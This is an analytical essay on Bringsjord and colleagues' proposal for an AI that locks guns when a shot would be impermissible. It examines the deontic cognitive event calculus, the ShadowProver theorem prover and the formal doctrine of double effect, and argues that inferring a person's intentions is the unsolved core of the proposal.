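# What an AI must know to verify whether a person's intentions and actions are permissible

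## What would a machine have to know to judge a person's conduct?

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to build systems that can apply ethical rules. Much of the work concerns what the machine itself may do, such as which way a driverless car may swerve. Some researchers apply the same reasoning to people. They propose a supervising machine that judges whether a person's act complies with an ethical code and that may block the act if it does not. Such a machine needs facts that no camera records directly, including what the person is trying to do and whether the code allows it.

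*AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) proposes an AI that locks a gun whenever firing it would be wrong. The paper illustrates the idea with an alternative version of the mass shooting at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas. In this version, the AI knows that the rifle is in the man's car, and it knows where and for what purposes he may use it. When he readies the rifle in the parking lot, the AI "rules out self-defense" and locks it. The AI has already alerted Texas Rangers, who arrive with guns that an AI also guards. If the man continues his attack with a knife, the Rangers may shoot him, so their guns stay unlocked.

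Bringsjord and colleagues call this a blue-sky idea. They also suggest a simpler, related one, a car that shuts down when its driver is drunk. The car needs only one measurement, because a driver with more than 0.08 per cent alcohol in his blood may not drive, whatever he intends. No such measurement can establish whether a man with a rifle is acting in self-defence, and they do not explain how their AI rules that out.

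Suppose a person raises a gun at someone in a car park. He may be attacking, or defending himself against an attack the other person has begun. A machine in the gun, or in a camera on a lamp-post, has to determine which he is doing before it can judge him.

### Obligation, intention and double effect

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. It usually starts from a single modal operator, O, which turns a statement p into the statement "it is obligatory that p". Using the sign ¬ for "not", the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) defines an act p as forbidden when it is obligatory not to do it (O¬p), and as permitted when it is not obligatory not to do it (¬O¬p). The man in the car park may fire, then, if he has no duty to hold his fire. Permitted acts include those he must do and those that are optional, where he has no duty either way.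 If duties never conflict, every act is exactly one of obligatory, optional or forbidden. Knowing an act's deontic status, meaning whether it is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, is not enough to predict whether someone will do it, because people break their obligations.

An intention is what a person aims at, as an end or as a means. It differs from a desire, since a man may want his neighbour dead for years and never intend to kill him. According to the philosopher Michael Bratman, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) covers at length, the difference is commitment. Someone who intends to do something has settled on it, tends not to reopen the question, and works out how to do it, while even a person's strongest desire need not involve that commitment.

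Intention also differs from foresight. In *Intention*, Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man whose job is to pump water into the cistern of a house. He learns that someone has poisoned the water, and he keeps pumping. He foresees that the people in the house will drink poison, but that is not his aim. Many philosophers would still say that he poisons them intentionally, even though he does not intend to poison them, and they would hardly call him innocent. An act can be impermissible even when the person has no bad intentions.

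The doctrine of double effect rests on the contrast between intending a harm and foreseeing it. It holds that a person may sometimes cause a serious harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even though causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a man may kill an assailant if he intends to save his own life, does not intend the death, and uses no more force than he needs. Joseph Mangan's 1949 formulation sets four conditions: the act must be good or indifferent in itself; the person must intend the good effect and not the bad one; the bad effect must not produce the good one; and there must be a proportionately grave reason for allowing the harm. In the standard example, two bomber pilots kill the same number of civilians. The doctrine condemns the pilot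 who kills them to break the enemy's morale, but not the pilot who attacks a military target and foresees their deaths.

### What the two simulations did

Bringsjord and colleagues use the doctrine of double effect as the test that a guarded gun applies, and they ran two simulations of it. They wrote the situations as formulas in the deontic cognitive event calculus, a logic with operators for knowledge, belief, intention and obligation, and gave them to ShadowProver, an automated theorem prover.

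The first simulation, of the gunman, uses a principle of the form Φ → O(a, ¬α), where a is the person with the gun, α is the shot, and Φ is the condition that the shot would leave an innocent person unable to pursue any of his goals. The condition encodes the view that killing is wrong because it cuts a person off from every future goal. The prover derives that a ought not to fire, then looks for a proof that double effect overrides the prohibition. It finds none, and the gun locks. The derivation takes less than a second on an Apple laptop. In the second simulation, a police shot kills the gunman and saves four members of law enforcement, and the prover needs three seconds to show that the gun must not lock.

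Those times measure only deduction. The researchers wrote the premises by hand, and the premises already contain the hard part. One of them defines what it means for x to prevent y from reaching a goal. Under that definition, x must know that y desires the goal and intends to reach it, that y intends an act that will succeed unless x interferes, and that x's own act will block it, and x must then act. In the first simulation, x is most naturally read as the gunman and y as his victim. So before the prover can classify the shot as forbidden, someone has to supply what the gunman knows about the victim's intentions.

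In the first simulation, the gun locks because the prover fails to find an excuse, and a prover can only find an excuse that its premises support. If the man in the car park is defending himself but the premises leave out his attacker, the gun still locks, as it would for a murderer.

Newswise's *Could Smarter Guns Be the Key to Stopping Mass Shootings*, a publicity piece for the proposal, says the simulations show that ethical AI can perceive a person's intent and surroundings in 2.3 seconds. Neither simulation perceives anything, and the figure does not match the times in the paper. The Next Web's *Researchers propose ‘ethically correct AI’ for smart guns* (2021) was more careful. Its reporter liked the idea but noted that the paper does not describe building a smart gun, and thought it took a leap of faith to suppose that an AI could tell a home invasion from domestic violence.

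### The two requirements

The authors do say what the missing knowledge would have to include. A critic might object that terrorists will use rifles with no AI inside. They reply that an AI elsewhere in a city full of sensors could watch and intervene, and that wherever the AI sits it must meet certain core requirements. They list two, "put roughly". To check whether the acts of any human h comply with double effect, the AI must, at any time t, "at least be able to come to know/believe" these facts:

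1. The human's intentions: (¬)I(h, t, φ)
2. Forbiddenness or permissibility: (¬)O(a, t, σ, ¬φ)

φ is a state of affairs that includes the use of a weapon, and σ is the situation. I(h, t, φ) means that h intends at time t that φ should come about. The bracketed ¬ means that the machine must be able to conclude either that h intends φ or that h does not. O(a, t, σ, ¬φ) means that in situation σ agent a is under an obligation at time t that φ not come about, so φ is forbidden to a. With ¬ in front, it means that φ is permitted. For the man in the car park, φ might be that he shoots the other person. The machine must be able to find out whether he intends this and whether it is permissible in the circumstances.

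The second formula refers to an agent a, although the first formula and the sentence introducing the second concern the human h. If a were the overseeing AI, the formula would require the AI to know its own duties, which would not help it verify anything about h. The stated purpose makes sense only if the obligation is the human's, so a is best read as h. On that reading, neither formula covers whether the machine itself may block the man.

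Bringsjord and colleagues write "at least" because they claim that these two abilities are necessary for verifying compliance, not that they are sufficient. Mangan's conditions require more, since someone has to weigh the harm against the benefit and work out which causes the other. "Come to" means that the machine must be able to find out what everyone in the car park intends, though it need not know in advance. In the case of a gun, it must find out before the shot.

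Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, writes K for "knows" and B for "believes". Only K guarantees truth, so if an agent knows that φ, then φ is true. On the usual account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), an agent knows something when it is true in every possible situation that fits the agent's information. The entry's example is Zoe, who has good hearing but cannot see her yard. A hen there is always clucking, and the dog, if there is one, never barks. Zoe knows that there is a hen but not whether there is a dog, because what she hears fits both possibilities. The logic of the 2021 proposal defines knowledge by rules of proof instead of possible situations, but it too has the rule that whatever an agent knows is true. It also has a rule that an agent believes whatever it knows.

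A supervising machine that sees only a raised gun is in Zoe's position. Its information fits both attack and defence, so it does not know which it is watching, but it may still form a belief. If it wrongly believes that the defender is an attacker, it meets the first requirement as worded and locks the gun of a man who is about to be killed. Requiring knowledge would rule out that mistake, but on the strict account the machine would first have to rule out every situation in which the man is defending himself. The wording does not specify which standard the machine must meet.

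### From machines to people

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) first wrote the list for machines, in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, four years before it appeared in the gun proposal. They wanted to build artificial systems that obey the doctrine, and to check whether systems built by other people obey it. They saw that the second task requires knowing more than how a system behaves. They imagine two self-driving cars, each of which must hit either a human or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Because of that intention, its act violates double effect, although the other car's identical act does not.

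They add that a checker cannot infer a system's intention from a table of how much the system values each outcome. Almost anyone would highly value winning a million dollars, but few people intend to win it, because they know they have little chance.

So the checker needs some access to the inside of the system. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe a range of systems. At one end are black boxes, which they call impossible to verify. These take in information from their surroundings and put out actions, but reveal nothing else. An examiner could ask a black box to state its intentions, but would have to rely on the honesty of its report. At the other end are white boxes, whose intentions, beliefs and knowledge an examiner can read at any moment. These can be verified, at least in theory. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's "gray box requirement" sets out the least that a system in between has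 to expose. For any autonomous system a, at any time t, "we should at least be able to assert the following, if true": the system's intentions, (¬)I(a, t, φ), and its prohibitions, ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬φ).

The 2021 list is this list with small changes. The first formula replaces the system a with the human h, but the second keeps the letter a, which probably explains the oddity above. The second formula also adds brackets around its first ¬. This is an improvement, because without them the formula expresses only that φ is *not* forbidden, and a machine that blocks acts also needs to express that φ is forbidden. The 2021 list drops the words "if true", which guaranteed that whatever the checker asserts about the system is correct. That guarantee still holds with "know" but not with "believe".

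The difficulty comes from replacing the system with a human. For an artificial system, the gray box requirement works as a design specification, and engineers can meet it by rebuilding any system whose intentions are not accessible. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's first example is a planning program that receives an explicit goal from its user, so anyone who has the program knows "trivially" what it intends. Their second example is a system that only maximises a numerical reward and has no stated goal, and they suggest adding one.

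Nobody can rebuild the man in the car park. The machine can observe only his surroundings and his actions, so to the machine he is a black box, which by the 2017 standard is impossible to verify. The machine could ask him, but an attacker has every reason to claim self-defense, and an honest defender would give the same answer. People infer one another's intentions from conduct, setting and history, so a person is perhaps less opaque than the sealed device that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had in mind. But this is still inference from outside, and the gray box requirement was meant to spare the examiner from relying on it. The 2021 paper applies the requirement to humans without describing how to make the inference.

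The second requirement also becomes harder. The planning program chooses from a fixed set of actions, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord need only a ranking that marks each action as forbidden, neutral or obligatory. An engineer could write that ranking before the program runs. A person's acts are not labelled in advance. The description "raises a gun at another person" fits both the attacker and the defender, so a ranking that relies on it cannot forbid one act and permit the other.

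## How is knowledge of minds and duties written in logic?

A machine can use formulas such as I(h, t, φ) and O(a, t, σ, ¬φ) only if it has rules for deriving them from other formulas. The natural first choice is first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics. It has names for things, predicates for their properties and relations, the connectives "and", "or", "not" and "if", and the quantifiers "all" and "some". Good provers for it have existed for decades, but it produces errors when used to describe what a person knows.

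### Moe and the knife

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord show this with a proof of five lines. An agent a, perhaps a detective, knows that the owner of a certain knife is the killer. He does not know that Moe is the killer. In fact, Moe owns the knife. Suppose that K is an ordinary first-order predicate, like "is taller than":

1. K(a, Killer(owner(knife))): given
2. ¬K(a, Killer(Moe)): given
3. Moe = owner(knife): given
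4. K(a, Killer(Moe)): from 1 and 3, by substitution
5. Contradiction: from 2 and 4

The premises can all be true together, since they fit any detective who has found the weapon but not yet traced it. The mistake comes at line 4. First-order logic lets us replace a name with any other name for the same thing, which is usually harmless. For example, if Moe is six feet tall, so is the owner of the knife. But the swap can fail for knowledge, which depends on how a person thinks of a thing and not only on which thing it is. Logicians call contexts that allow the swap extensional and those that don't intensional (with an s, and with no special connection to intending). Belief, desire and intention are intensional too.

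The same mistake could matter in the car park if the man is fighting off a masked attacker who, unknown to him, is his brother. The machine recognises both faces. If it reasons in first-order logic, it will wrongly infer "he intends to shoot his brother" from "he intends to shoot the attacker". And since every formula follows from a contradiction, a prover that starts from premises like the detective's can prove both that the gun must lock and that it must not. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord make this objection to two earlier extensional computer models of double effect, one by Fiona Berreby and colleagues and one by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya.

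### A language for acts, times and minds

*On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) lists requirements for a logic that could replace first-order logic in modeling ethical principles. The logic needs several modal operators, because these principles mention beliefs, intentions and obligations together. The operators must include times, because the principles concern what a person intended when he acted, not an hour earlier. The logic also needs quantifiers, so that it can compare actions and rank them by their consequences.

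The logic also needs a way to express beliefs that a person has about himself *as* himself. A man who sees on a security screen that someone is about to be shot may not realise that he is looking at himself. He then believes that the man on the screen is in danger without having the belief that would make him duck, "I am in danger". A version of double effect that allows self-sacrifice needs this distinction, because it lets a person use a harm as a means if he knows that it falls only on himself.

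They add three requirements for the reasoning program. It should handle simple arithmetic and causation, explain its conclusions in a form people can check, and find the most ethical action available as well as assess a proposed one. They leave uncertainty and counterfactuals off the core list, though they say some ethical theories may need both.

The gun simulations use the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC), a logic in which each object has a type. The types include agents, which may or may not be human, moments, events, and types of action such as eating. An action is an event that an agent carries out. A fluent is a state of the world that can change, such as the gun being loaded. The first-order core of DCEC is the event calculus, a theory of how events change fluents. In this notation, happens(e, t) means that event e occurs at time t, and holds(f, t) means that fluent f is true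 at time t. Loading a gun initiates the fluent "loaded", and firing the last round terminates it.

DCEC adds modal operators to this core. K(a, t, φ), B(a, t, φ) and I(a, t, φ) mean that agent a, at time t, knows, believes or intends φ. D stands for desire, P for perception, S for saying something to someone, and C for common knowledge, which everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. Because φ may itself contain operators, DCEC can express one mind's knowledge of another. The first of the two requirements, that the supervising machine m knows that the human h intends φ, is written K(m, t, I(h, t, φ)).

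The obligation operator is dyadic, meaning it relates a duty to a condition. O(a, t, φ, χ) means that at time t, if φ is true, agent a ought to see to it that χ. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord chose this form because the simpler operator of standard deontic logic leads to contradictions. *Tentacular Artificial Intelligence, and the Architecture Thereof, Introduced* (Bringsjord and colleagues, 2018), a paper on networks of cooperating devices, gives the example of a software agent in a car that ought to check the weather if it notices something unusual, such as a crowd at the store. Here φ is "something is unusual" and χ is "the agent checks the weather a moment later."

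In the published grammar, χ can only be the performance or non-performance of an action. The second requirement in the 2021 proposal does not quite fit because its φ is a state of affairs. The easiest fix is to let φ be the firing itself.

### What follows from what

DCEC uses rules of proof to draw conclusions, and the rules below matter most for a supervising machine. Γ is a set of formulas, and Γ ⊢ φ means that φ is provable from Γ.

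| From | conclude | In words |
|---|---|---|
| P(a, t, φ) | K(a, t, φ) | Agents know what they perceive. |
| K(a, t, φ) | B(a, t, φ) | Agents believe what they know. |
| K(a, t, φ) | φ | What an agent knows is true. |
| K(a, t₁, Γ), Γ ⊢ φ, t₁ ≤ t₂ | K(a, t₂, φ) | Agents know, then and later, whatever follows from what they know. |
| S(h, m, t, φ) | B(m, t, B(h, t, φ)) | If h tells m that φ, m believes that h believes φ. |

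The first and third rules together make perception infallible. If a camera mistakes a phone for a gun, then in DCEC's terms it has not perceived a gun. If an engineer still enters the camera's reading as a P-formula, the prover will derive from this false premise that there is a gun. Some of the same researchers later supplemented DCEC with a second calculus for uncertain reasoning, in *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception* (Bringsjord, Giancola and colleagues, 2024).

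Peveler, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2017) state in *Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems* that knowledge cannot be inferred from belief. So a machine that believes the man is an attacker cannot conclude from that belief that it knows he is one.

Under the rule for testimony, if the man shouts that the other person attacked first, the machine concludes that he believes this, but not that it is true. The rule makes no exception for liars, who do not believe what they say. People in a meeting usually have little reason to deceive each other, so the rule suits the system that Peveler and colleagues describe, a meeting room whose AI tracks what each participant believes and can correct someone who missed part of the discussion.

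Under a further rule, parallel to the fourth, if something follows from an agent's beliefs at one time, the agent believes it from then on. Knowledge can safely persist like this because it is true, but the rule also makes mistaken beliefs persist. Suppose the machine believes at noon that the man started the fight, and learns a minute later that he did not. Under this rule, it keeps the old belief beside the new one. Its beliefs are now contradictory, and because they are closed under proof, it believes everything. A working supervisor would need some way to drop beliefs it learns are false.

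### From duty to intention

None of the rules so far yields an intention unless an intention is already in the premises. One rule does, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord label it R14. It has three premises:

1. B(a, t, φ): the agent believes that condition φ holds.
2. B(a, t, O(a, t, φ, χ)): the agent believes that it ought to see to χ under φ.
3. O(a, t, φ, χ): the agent actually has that obligation.

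The conclusion is K(a, t, I(a, t, χ)), which means that the agent knows that it intends χ. By the truth rule, the agent does intend χ. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use R14 in a simulation of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for two people. The agent ought to save them and believes that it ought to, so the prover derives that it intends to save them.

R14 is a reasonable specification for a robot, since engineers can build a robot that adopts its known duties as goals. It is a much stranger assumption about a gunman. Suppose the man in the car park is an attacker who knows he ought not to fire. He believes that he is in situation σ, he believes that in σ he has a duty not to fire, and he does have that duty. R14 then implies that he intends not to fire. If the machine knows the premises, it also "knows" this conclusion, because its knowledge is closed under proof.

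Another rule in the 2018 paper makes matters worse: if an agent intends ψ at one time, it perceives ψ at a later time. Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores agents who fail to carry out their intentions. Combined with R14, the rule also implies that anyone who has a duty and believes that he has it fulfils it. The man intends not to fire, so he later perceives that he does not fire, which means he knows that he does not, and therefore he does not. If he fires anyway, the machine's premises are inconsistent. The 2017 version of the rule covers only intentions to perform an action, so it avoids that contradiction, but R14 still implies that the attacker intends not to fire, alongside his intention to fire.

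R14 implies nothing about people who do wrong with a clear conscience, such as a fanatic who sincerely thinks he may kill, because they do not believe they have the duty they are violating. It also leads to false conclusions about people who knowingly do wrong. It works for conscientious people, whom the machine least needs to stop.

The group knew that people act against their own principles, which is the subject of *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof* (Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar and colleagues, 2014). Its example is Jones, who knows that he ought not to drink until he passes out, earnestly desires not to, and does so anyway. The 2019 paper also has a milder rule in a simplified version of the calculus. Under this rule, if an agent believes that φ holds and that he ought to see to χ if φ holds, then he has χ as a *goal*. The simplified calculus has no rule that turns goals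 into actions, so Jones can have sobriety as a goal and still get drunk. But under the milder rule, every attacker who recognises his duty still has the goal of holding his fire.

ShadowProver lets its users change the rules, so they could easily restrict R14 to machines. DCEC would then have no rule for a supervising machine to infer a person's intentions from his circumstances, and someone would have to supply every intention as a premise. The grammar permits P(m, t, I(h, t, φ)), "the machine perceives that the man intends φ", but no rule determines when a sensor reading justifies asserting this.

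### Preventing someone from reaching a goal

The gun simulations' definition of prevention is a premise of this kind. Written as a predicate, Prev(x, y, g, a, t), where x prevents y from achieving goal g by doing a at time t, it is a good example of how attitudes nest. Take x to be the machine m, y the man h, and a the locking of his gun. Simplifying the notation slightly, the four components that Bringsjord and colleagues give are:

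1. K(m, t, D(h, t, g) ∧ I(h, t, g)): the machine knows that the man desires g and intends to achieve it.
2. K(m, t, I(h, t, a′) ∧ (a′ achieves g unless m blocks it)): the machine knows that he intends an act a′ which will reach his goal unless the machine blocks it.
3. K(m, t, a → ¬g): the machine knows that locking the gun will block the goal.
4. The machine locks the gun.

The first two components both include the first epistemic requirement, knowledge of what the man intends. Only true things can be known, so he must really have those intentions. This has an odd result if the machine mistakes a defender for an attacker and locks his gun, and he dies. His goal was to survive by shooting back, but the machine did not know this, so by the definition it did not prevent him from achieving that goal. The simulations' ban on cutting people off from their goals therefore does not cover the machine's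 fatal error.

When x is the gunman and y his victim, the machine m must know that x knows what y intends, which is written K(m, t, K(x, t, I(y, t, a′))). But a gunman who fires into a crowd may know nothing about anyone's plans. Bringsjord and colleagues could reply that he knows that everyone there wants to go on living, and that any further goal requires it. This helps with the first component of the definition but not with the third, which requires him to know that his shot will block the goal. If he would miss, he cannot know this, because it is not true. Read literally, the definition does not count a gunman who would miss as preventing anything, however hard he tries.

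### Possible worlds, and knowing too much

Most logics of knowledge and obligation give their operators a meaning that does not depend on rules of proof. On the account that explained Zoe's knowledge of the hen, a person knows something when it is true in every situation compatible with their information. Obligation can be defined in the same way. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) adds duties to the situation calculus, a logic of action, and counts φ as obligatory in a situation s when φ is true in every situation that is "deontically accessible" from s. These are roughly the situations in which the agent meets their obligations. For example, the agent has a duty to keep the door locked when the door is locked in all of these situations.

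Govindarajulu and Bringsjord reject possible worlds and give DCEC a proof-theoretic semantics, in which an operator means whatever its rules allow us to derive. This makes the logic easy to extend, since anyone who adds an operator only has to add rules for it. But without possible worlds, a person who doubts a rule can no longer test it by looking for a situation in which its premises are true and its conclusion false. Such a situation is easy to imagine for R14, since a man might know he has a duty and not intend to fulfil it. In DCEC, R14 is part of what "intends" and "ought" mean, so the description of this man is a contradiction, even if such men exist.

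Belief-desire-intention logics are the best-known alternative for describing agents. In Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff's 1991 version, an agent has separate sets of possible worlds for its beliefs, goals and intentions, and it intends whatever is true in every world in the intention set. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* instead defines intention in terms of beliefs and goals. Roughly, an agent intends something if it has chosen that thing as a goal and will not give up the goal until it believes it has succeeded or cannot succeed. This is close to Bratman's idea of commitment.

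In this tradition, intentions come from desires, not duties. In *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025), a formal vocabulary for such agents, beliefs motivate desires and every intention fulfills some desire. This is a better starting point than duties for understanding an attacker, who is probably doing what he wants rather than what he ought to do, but the machine must still find out what he wants.

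Possible-worlds logics have a well-known flaw called logical omniscience. Logical truths are true in every possible world, so every agent knows all of them. Whatever follows from what an agent knows is also true in all of that agent's worlds, so the agent knows that too. Real people miss many consequences of what they know. Someone can know all the rules of chess, for example, without knowing whether White can force a win.

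DCEC has no possible worlds, but it has much the same flaw, because under one of its rules an agent knows everything that can be proved from what it knows. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that normal humans do not reason this way, and defend the rule as a model of organisations and other deliberate, strategic agents. The man in the car park is not such an agent, and the rule can misjudge him. Suppose he knows that bullets go through car doors, that a child is hiding behind a certain door, and that he is aiming at it, but in his panic he has not put these facts together. Under the rule, he knows that his shot will hit the child, so the machine will treat a harm that never occurred to him as one that he foresaw.

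DCEC handles intention better. Rao and Georgeff define intention as truth throughout a set of possible worlds, so an agent intends everything that follows logically from what it intends, including outcomes it does not want. DCEC's rules let an agent know and believe whatever can be proved from what it knows and believes, but they do not extend intention in this way. A man can therefore intend to stop his attacker and know that this will kill the attacker without intending the death. The doctrine of double effect depends on this distinction. However, the machine also cannot infer that a man intends the means to an end just because he intends the end. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use a separate operator for means.

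### How ShadowProver searches for a proof

ShadowProver has to derive formulas in this language quickly without repeating the mistake about Moe. Such a prover can be built from existing first-order provers in two obvious ways. One is to treat K, B and the other operators as ordinary predicates, which is fast but leads to the contradiction above. The other is to describe the whole proof system of DCEC inside first-order logic, which is accurate but can be extremely slow.

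ShadowProver takes a middle course that its designers call shadowing. Given a set of premises Γ and a goal φ, it proceeds as follows, in the version that Govindarajulu and colleagues sketch:

1. Replace every modal formula in Γ and φ with a single symbol that has no internal structure, using the same symbol each time the same formula occurs.
2. Give the result to a first-order prover. If it finds a proof, stop and return it.
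3. If not, go back to the original formulas and apply every modal rule that fits, adding the conclusions to Γ.
4. Reason forward inside each modal context too, for example by working out what follows from everything that John believes, and add those conclusions.
5. If steps 3 and 4 have added nothing new, report failure. Otherwise return to step 1 with the larger set.

In the knife example, step 1 turns "a knows that the knife's owner is the killer" into one symbol, p, and "a knows that Moe is the killer" into another, q. The premises become p, ¬q and Moe = owner(knife). Because p contains no name to replace, the contradiction disappears, as it should. If the detective later learns that Moe owns the knife, step 4 can use that knowledge to derive, correctly, that he knows that Moe is the killer.

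The paper's own test example is simpler. John believes that he is happy and believes that he is smiling, and the goal is to prove that he believes both together. On the first pass, these three statements are unrelated symbols, so the first-order prover fails. Step 4 combines the two beliefs, and the second pass succeeds.

ShadowProver is quick on small problems. For the two trolley cases, with 39 and 38 formulas, it took 0.57 seconds in total to check that the action was not forbidden and that the agent intended a good effect and no bad one. But no method can decide, for every set of premises and every formula, whether the formula follows, because DCEC contains first-order logic, which is undecidable. Given unlimited time, a well-designed prover will find any first-order proof that exists, but it may search forever when there is none. ShadowProver's stopping test in step 5 does not guarantee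 that the search ends, because the rules can keep producing new formulas. Common knowledge alone generates an endless series of them: everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord are "cautiously optimistic". They point out that people who verify software face the same obstacle and routinely cope with it, and they suggest storing common patterns of proof for reuse. A gun guard has an extra difficulty, because it locks the gun if the prover finds no excuse for the shot, and in practice the prover has to stop after a fixed time. If it stops without finding an excuse, there may be none, or the prover may have needed slightly longer to find it. Govindarajulu and colleagues also left for future work a proof that their algorithm is complete, meaning that it finds every conclusion the rules support. Without that proof, there is no guarantee that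 the machine would find a defender's excuse even with unlimited time.

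## What does each clause of double effect require the machine to know?

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord define double effect twice, in English as clauses C1 to C5 and in logic as F1 to F5. The gun proposal repeats the English clauses almost unchanged. An agent's action complies with the doctrine if:

- C1: the action is not forbidden;
- C2: its net utility exceeds some positive amount γ;
- C3a: the agent intends only the good effects;
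- C3b: the agent intends none of the bad effects;
- C4: the bad effects are not a means to the good ones;
- C5: if there are bad effects, the agent would rather be in a different situation and not have to act.

The formal version is a predicate, DDE(Γ, σ, a, α, t, H). It means that given premises Γ, agent a complies with double effect by doing α in situation σ at time t, counting effects up to horizon H. Effects are fluents, and a utility function μ assigns each fluent a number at each moment, positive for good effects and negative for bad ones.

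Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the definition on two of the 19 trolley problems that Marc Hauser and colleagues had used in experiments on people. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for two people, P1 and P2, who cannot get out of the way. In the first problem, the agent can throw a switch that diverts the trolley to a second track, where it will kill a third person, P3. In the second, there is no switch, but the agent can stop the trolley by pushing P3 in front of it, which will kill P3. Double effect is supposed to permit throwing the switch but not pushing P3.

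### A prohibition with one negation too many

For C1 the machine must know that the action ranks as neutral or better. The preprint gives the formal clause F1 as:

Γ ⊬ ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t))

The sign ⊬ means "does not prove", and the formula after it means that the action is permitted. The whole line therefore means that the premises do not prove the action permitted, which is nearly the reverse of C1. If the premises are consistent, every action they prove forbidden passes, and every action they prove permitted fails.

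This is almost certainly a slip, and there are two ways to correct it. The first, Γ ⊢ ¬O(…), requires a proof from the premises that the action is permitted. The second, Γ ⊬ O(…), requires only that the premises do not prove it forbidden. The gray box requirement favours the first, because it lists ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬φ) among the things a checker must be able to assert. The choice matters when the premises prove neither that an action is permitted nor that it is forbidden. If the machine has no rule about firing guns in car parks, for example, the man's shot fails C1 under the first correction but passes under the second.

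C1 also makes the gun proposal circular. Bringsjord and colleagues let double effect override their ban on preventing people from achieving their goals. The police break that ban when they shoot the gunman, so their shot is permitted only if it satisfies double effect. But under C1, it satisfies double effect only if it is permitted. If the shot meets the other clauses, the definition is consistent with both "permitted" and "forbidden".

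Mangan's version of the doctrine avoids the circle because his first condition concerns the act in itself, apart from its effects. The machine must then know whether the code always forbids firing a gun, and work out whether this particular shot, with its effects, is permissible. The requirement that the machine know whether φ is forbidden does not distinguish between these two questions.

### Adding up the effects

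F2 makes C2 precise. Take every moment y after the action, up to the horizon H. At each one, add the utilities of all the fluents that the action initiates and subtract the utilities of all those that it terminates:

Σ over y from t+1 to H of [ Σ μ(f, y) for each f that α initiates − Σ μ(f, y) for each f that α terminates ] > γ

The machine must prove from the premises that this total exceeds γ. Because the utility of whatever the action ends is subtracted, ending something bad counts as a gain. In the trolley simulations, a person being dead has a utility of −1, everything else has a utility of 0, and γ is 0.5.

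It is unclear how the two lives saved enter this sum. An event ordinarily terminates a fluent that is already true, but nobody is dead when the agent throws the switch. If the sum includes only P3's death, it comes to −1 per moment, and throwing the switch fails F2. Throwing the switch passes only if preventing a death counts as terminating it. Then P1 and P2 contribute +2, P3 contributes −1, and the net gain is +1 per moment. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord ran the event calculus on each problem with and without the action, presumably to compare the deaths, but they do not explain this step.

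So C2 already involves a counterfactual. To credit the defender in the car park with saving his own life, the machine has to know that he would have died if he had not fired. That requires predicting what the other person was about to do, which depends partly on that person's intentions. The 2021 proposal's requirement about intentions applies to "any human", so it can cover the other person too, but it does not provide a prediction of what would have happened without the shot.

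Increasing the horizon H makes the clauses on intentions and means stricter, because there are more effects to check. But it makes F2 easier to satisfy when a benefit lasts, because the total grows with every moment while γ stays fixed. A benefit that exceeds the harm by 0.01 per moment fails the trolley threshold over ten moments and passes it over a hundred. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's claim that increasing H gives a stronger version of the doctrine is therefore wrong about F2 in such cases. The programmer must choose the horizon and the threshold together, and the doctrine contains no rule for doing so.

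### Proving innocence and failing to prove guilt

C3a requires the agent to intend only good effects. F3a is weaker, requiring only that the premises prove he intends at least one good effect, which may be the start of something good or the end of something bad. A bracketed note adds that F2 should still hold after "removing all other good effects". This stops a person from justifying an act by benefits he did not intend. If a man shoots someone to protect his car, and the shot happens to save a child, protecting the car must justify the death on its own.

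Taken literally, though, the note is too strict. If the only good effect counted is saving P1, the switch scores +1 for P1 and −1 for P3. This totals 0, which is below the threshold, so the agent would fail even though he is trying to save two people. The note makes sense if it removes only the good effects the agent does not intend, and then the machine must know all of his good intentions.

F3b deals with bad intentions. For every bad effect f and every moment y up to the horizon, it requires:

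Γ ⊬ I(a, t, Holds(f, y))

F3b requires only that the premises do not prove that the agent intends f. (A matching formula covers the intention to end something good.) Suppose the bad effect is the death of the other person in the car park. The man fails F3b only if the machine's premises prove that he intends this death. He passes if they prove that he does not, and also if they prove neither, as when the machine has no information about his intentions.

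A stricter clause would put the negation inside the proof:

Γ ⊢ ¬I(a, t, Holds(f, y))

Now he passes only if the premises prove that he does *not* intend the death. The gun proposal's requirement about intentions is closer to this strict clause than to F3b, because it requires the machine to be able to conclude that a man lacks an intention. Under F3b, a machine could pass a man without being able to conclude anything about what he intends.

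The strict clause would be very hard to satisfy in DCEC. R14 lets the prover conclude that an agent has an intention, but none of the published rules leads directly to the conclusion that he lacks one. Someone would have to add a premise for each harm the shot might cause, stating that the man does not intend it, and he would fail the clause if any premise were missing. For example, if his bullet might hit a window behind his attacker, he would need a premise stating that he does not intend to hit the window.

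The machine must also distinguish ¬I(a, t, φ) from I(a, t, ¬φ). A defender who does not intend his attacker's death may have no intention about whether the attacker survives. If the machine required an intention to avoid the harm, it would condemn most of the people the doctrine of double effect is meant to excuse.

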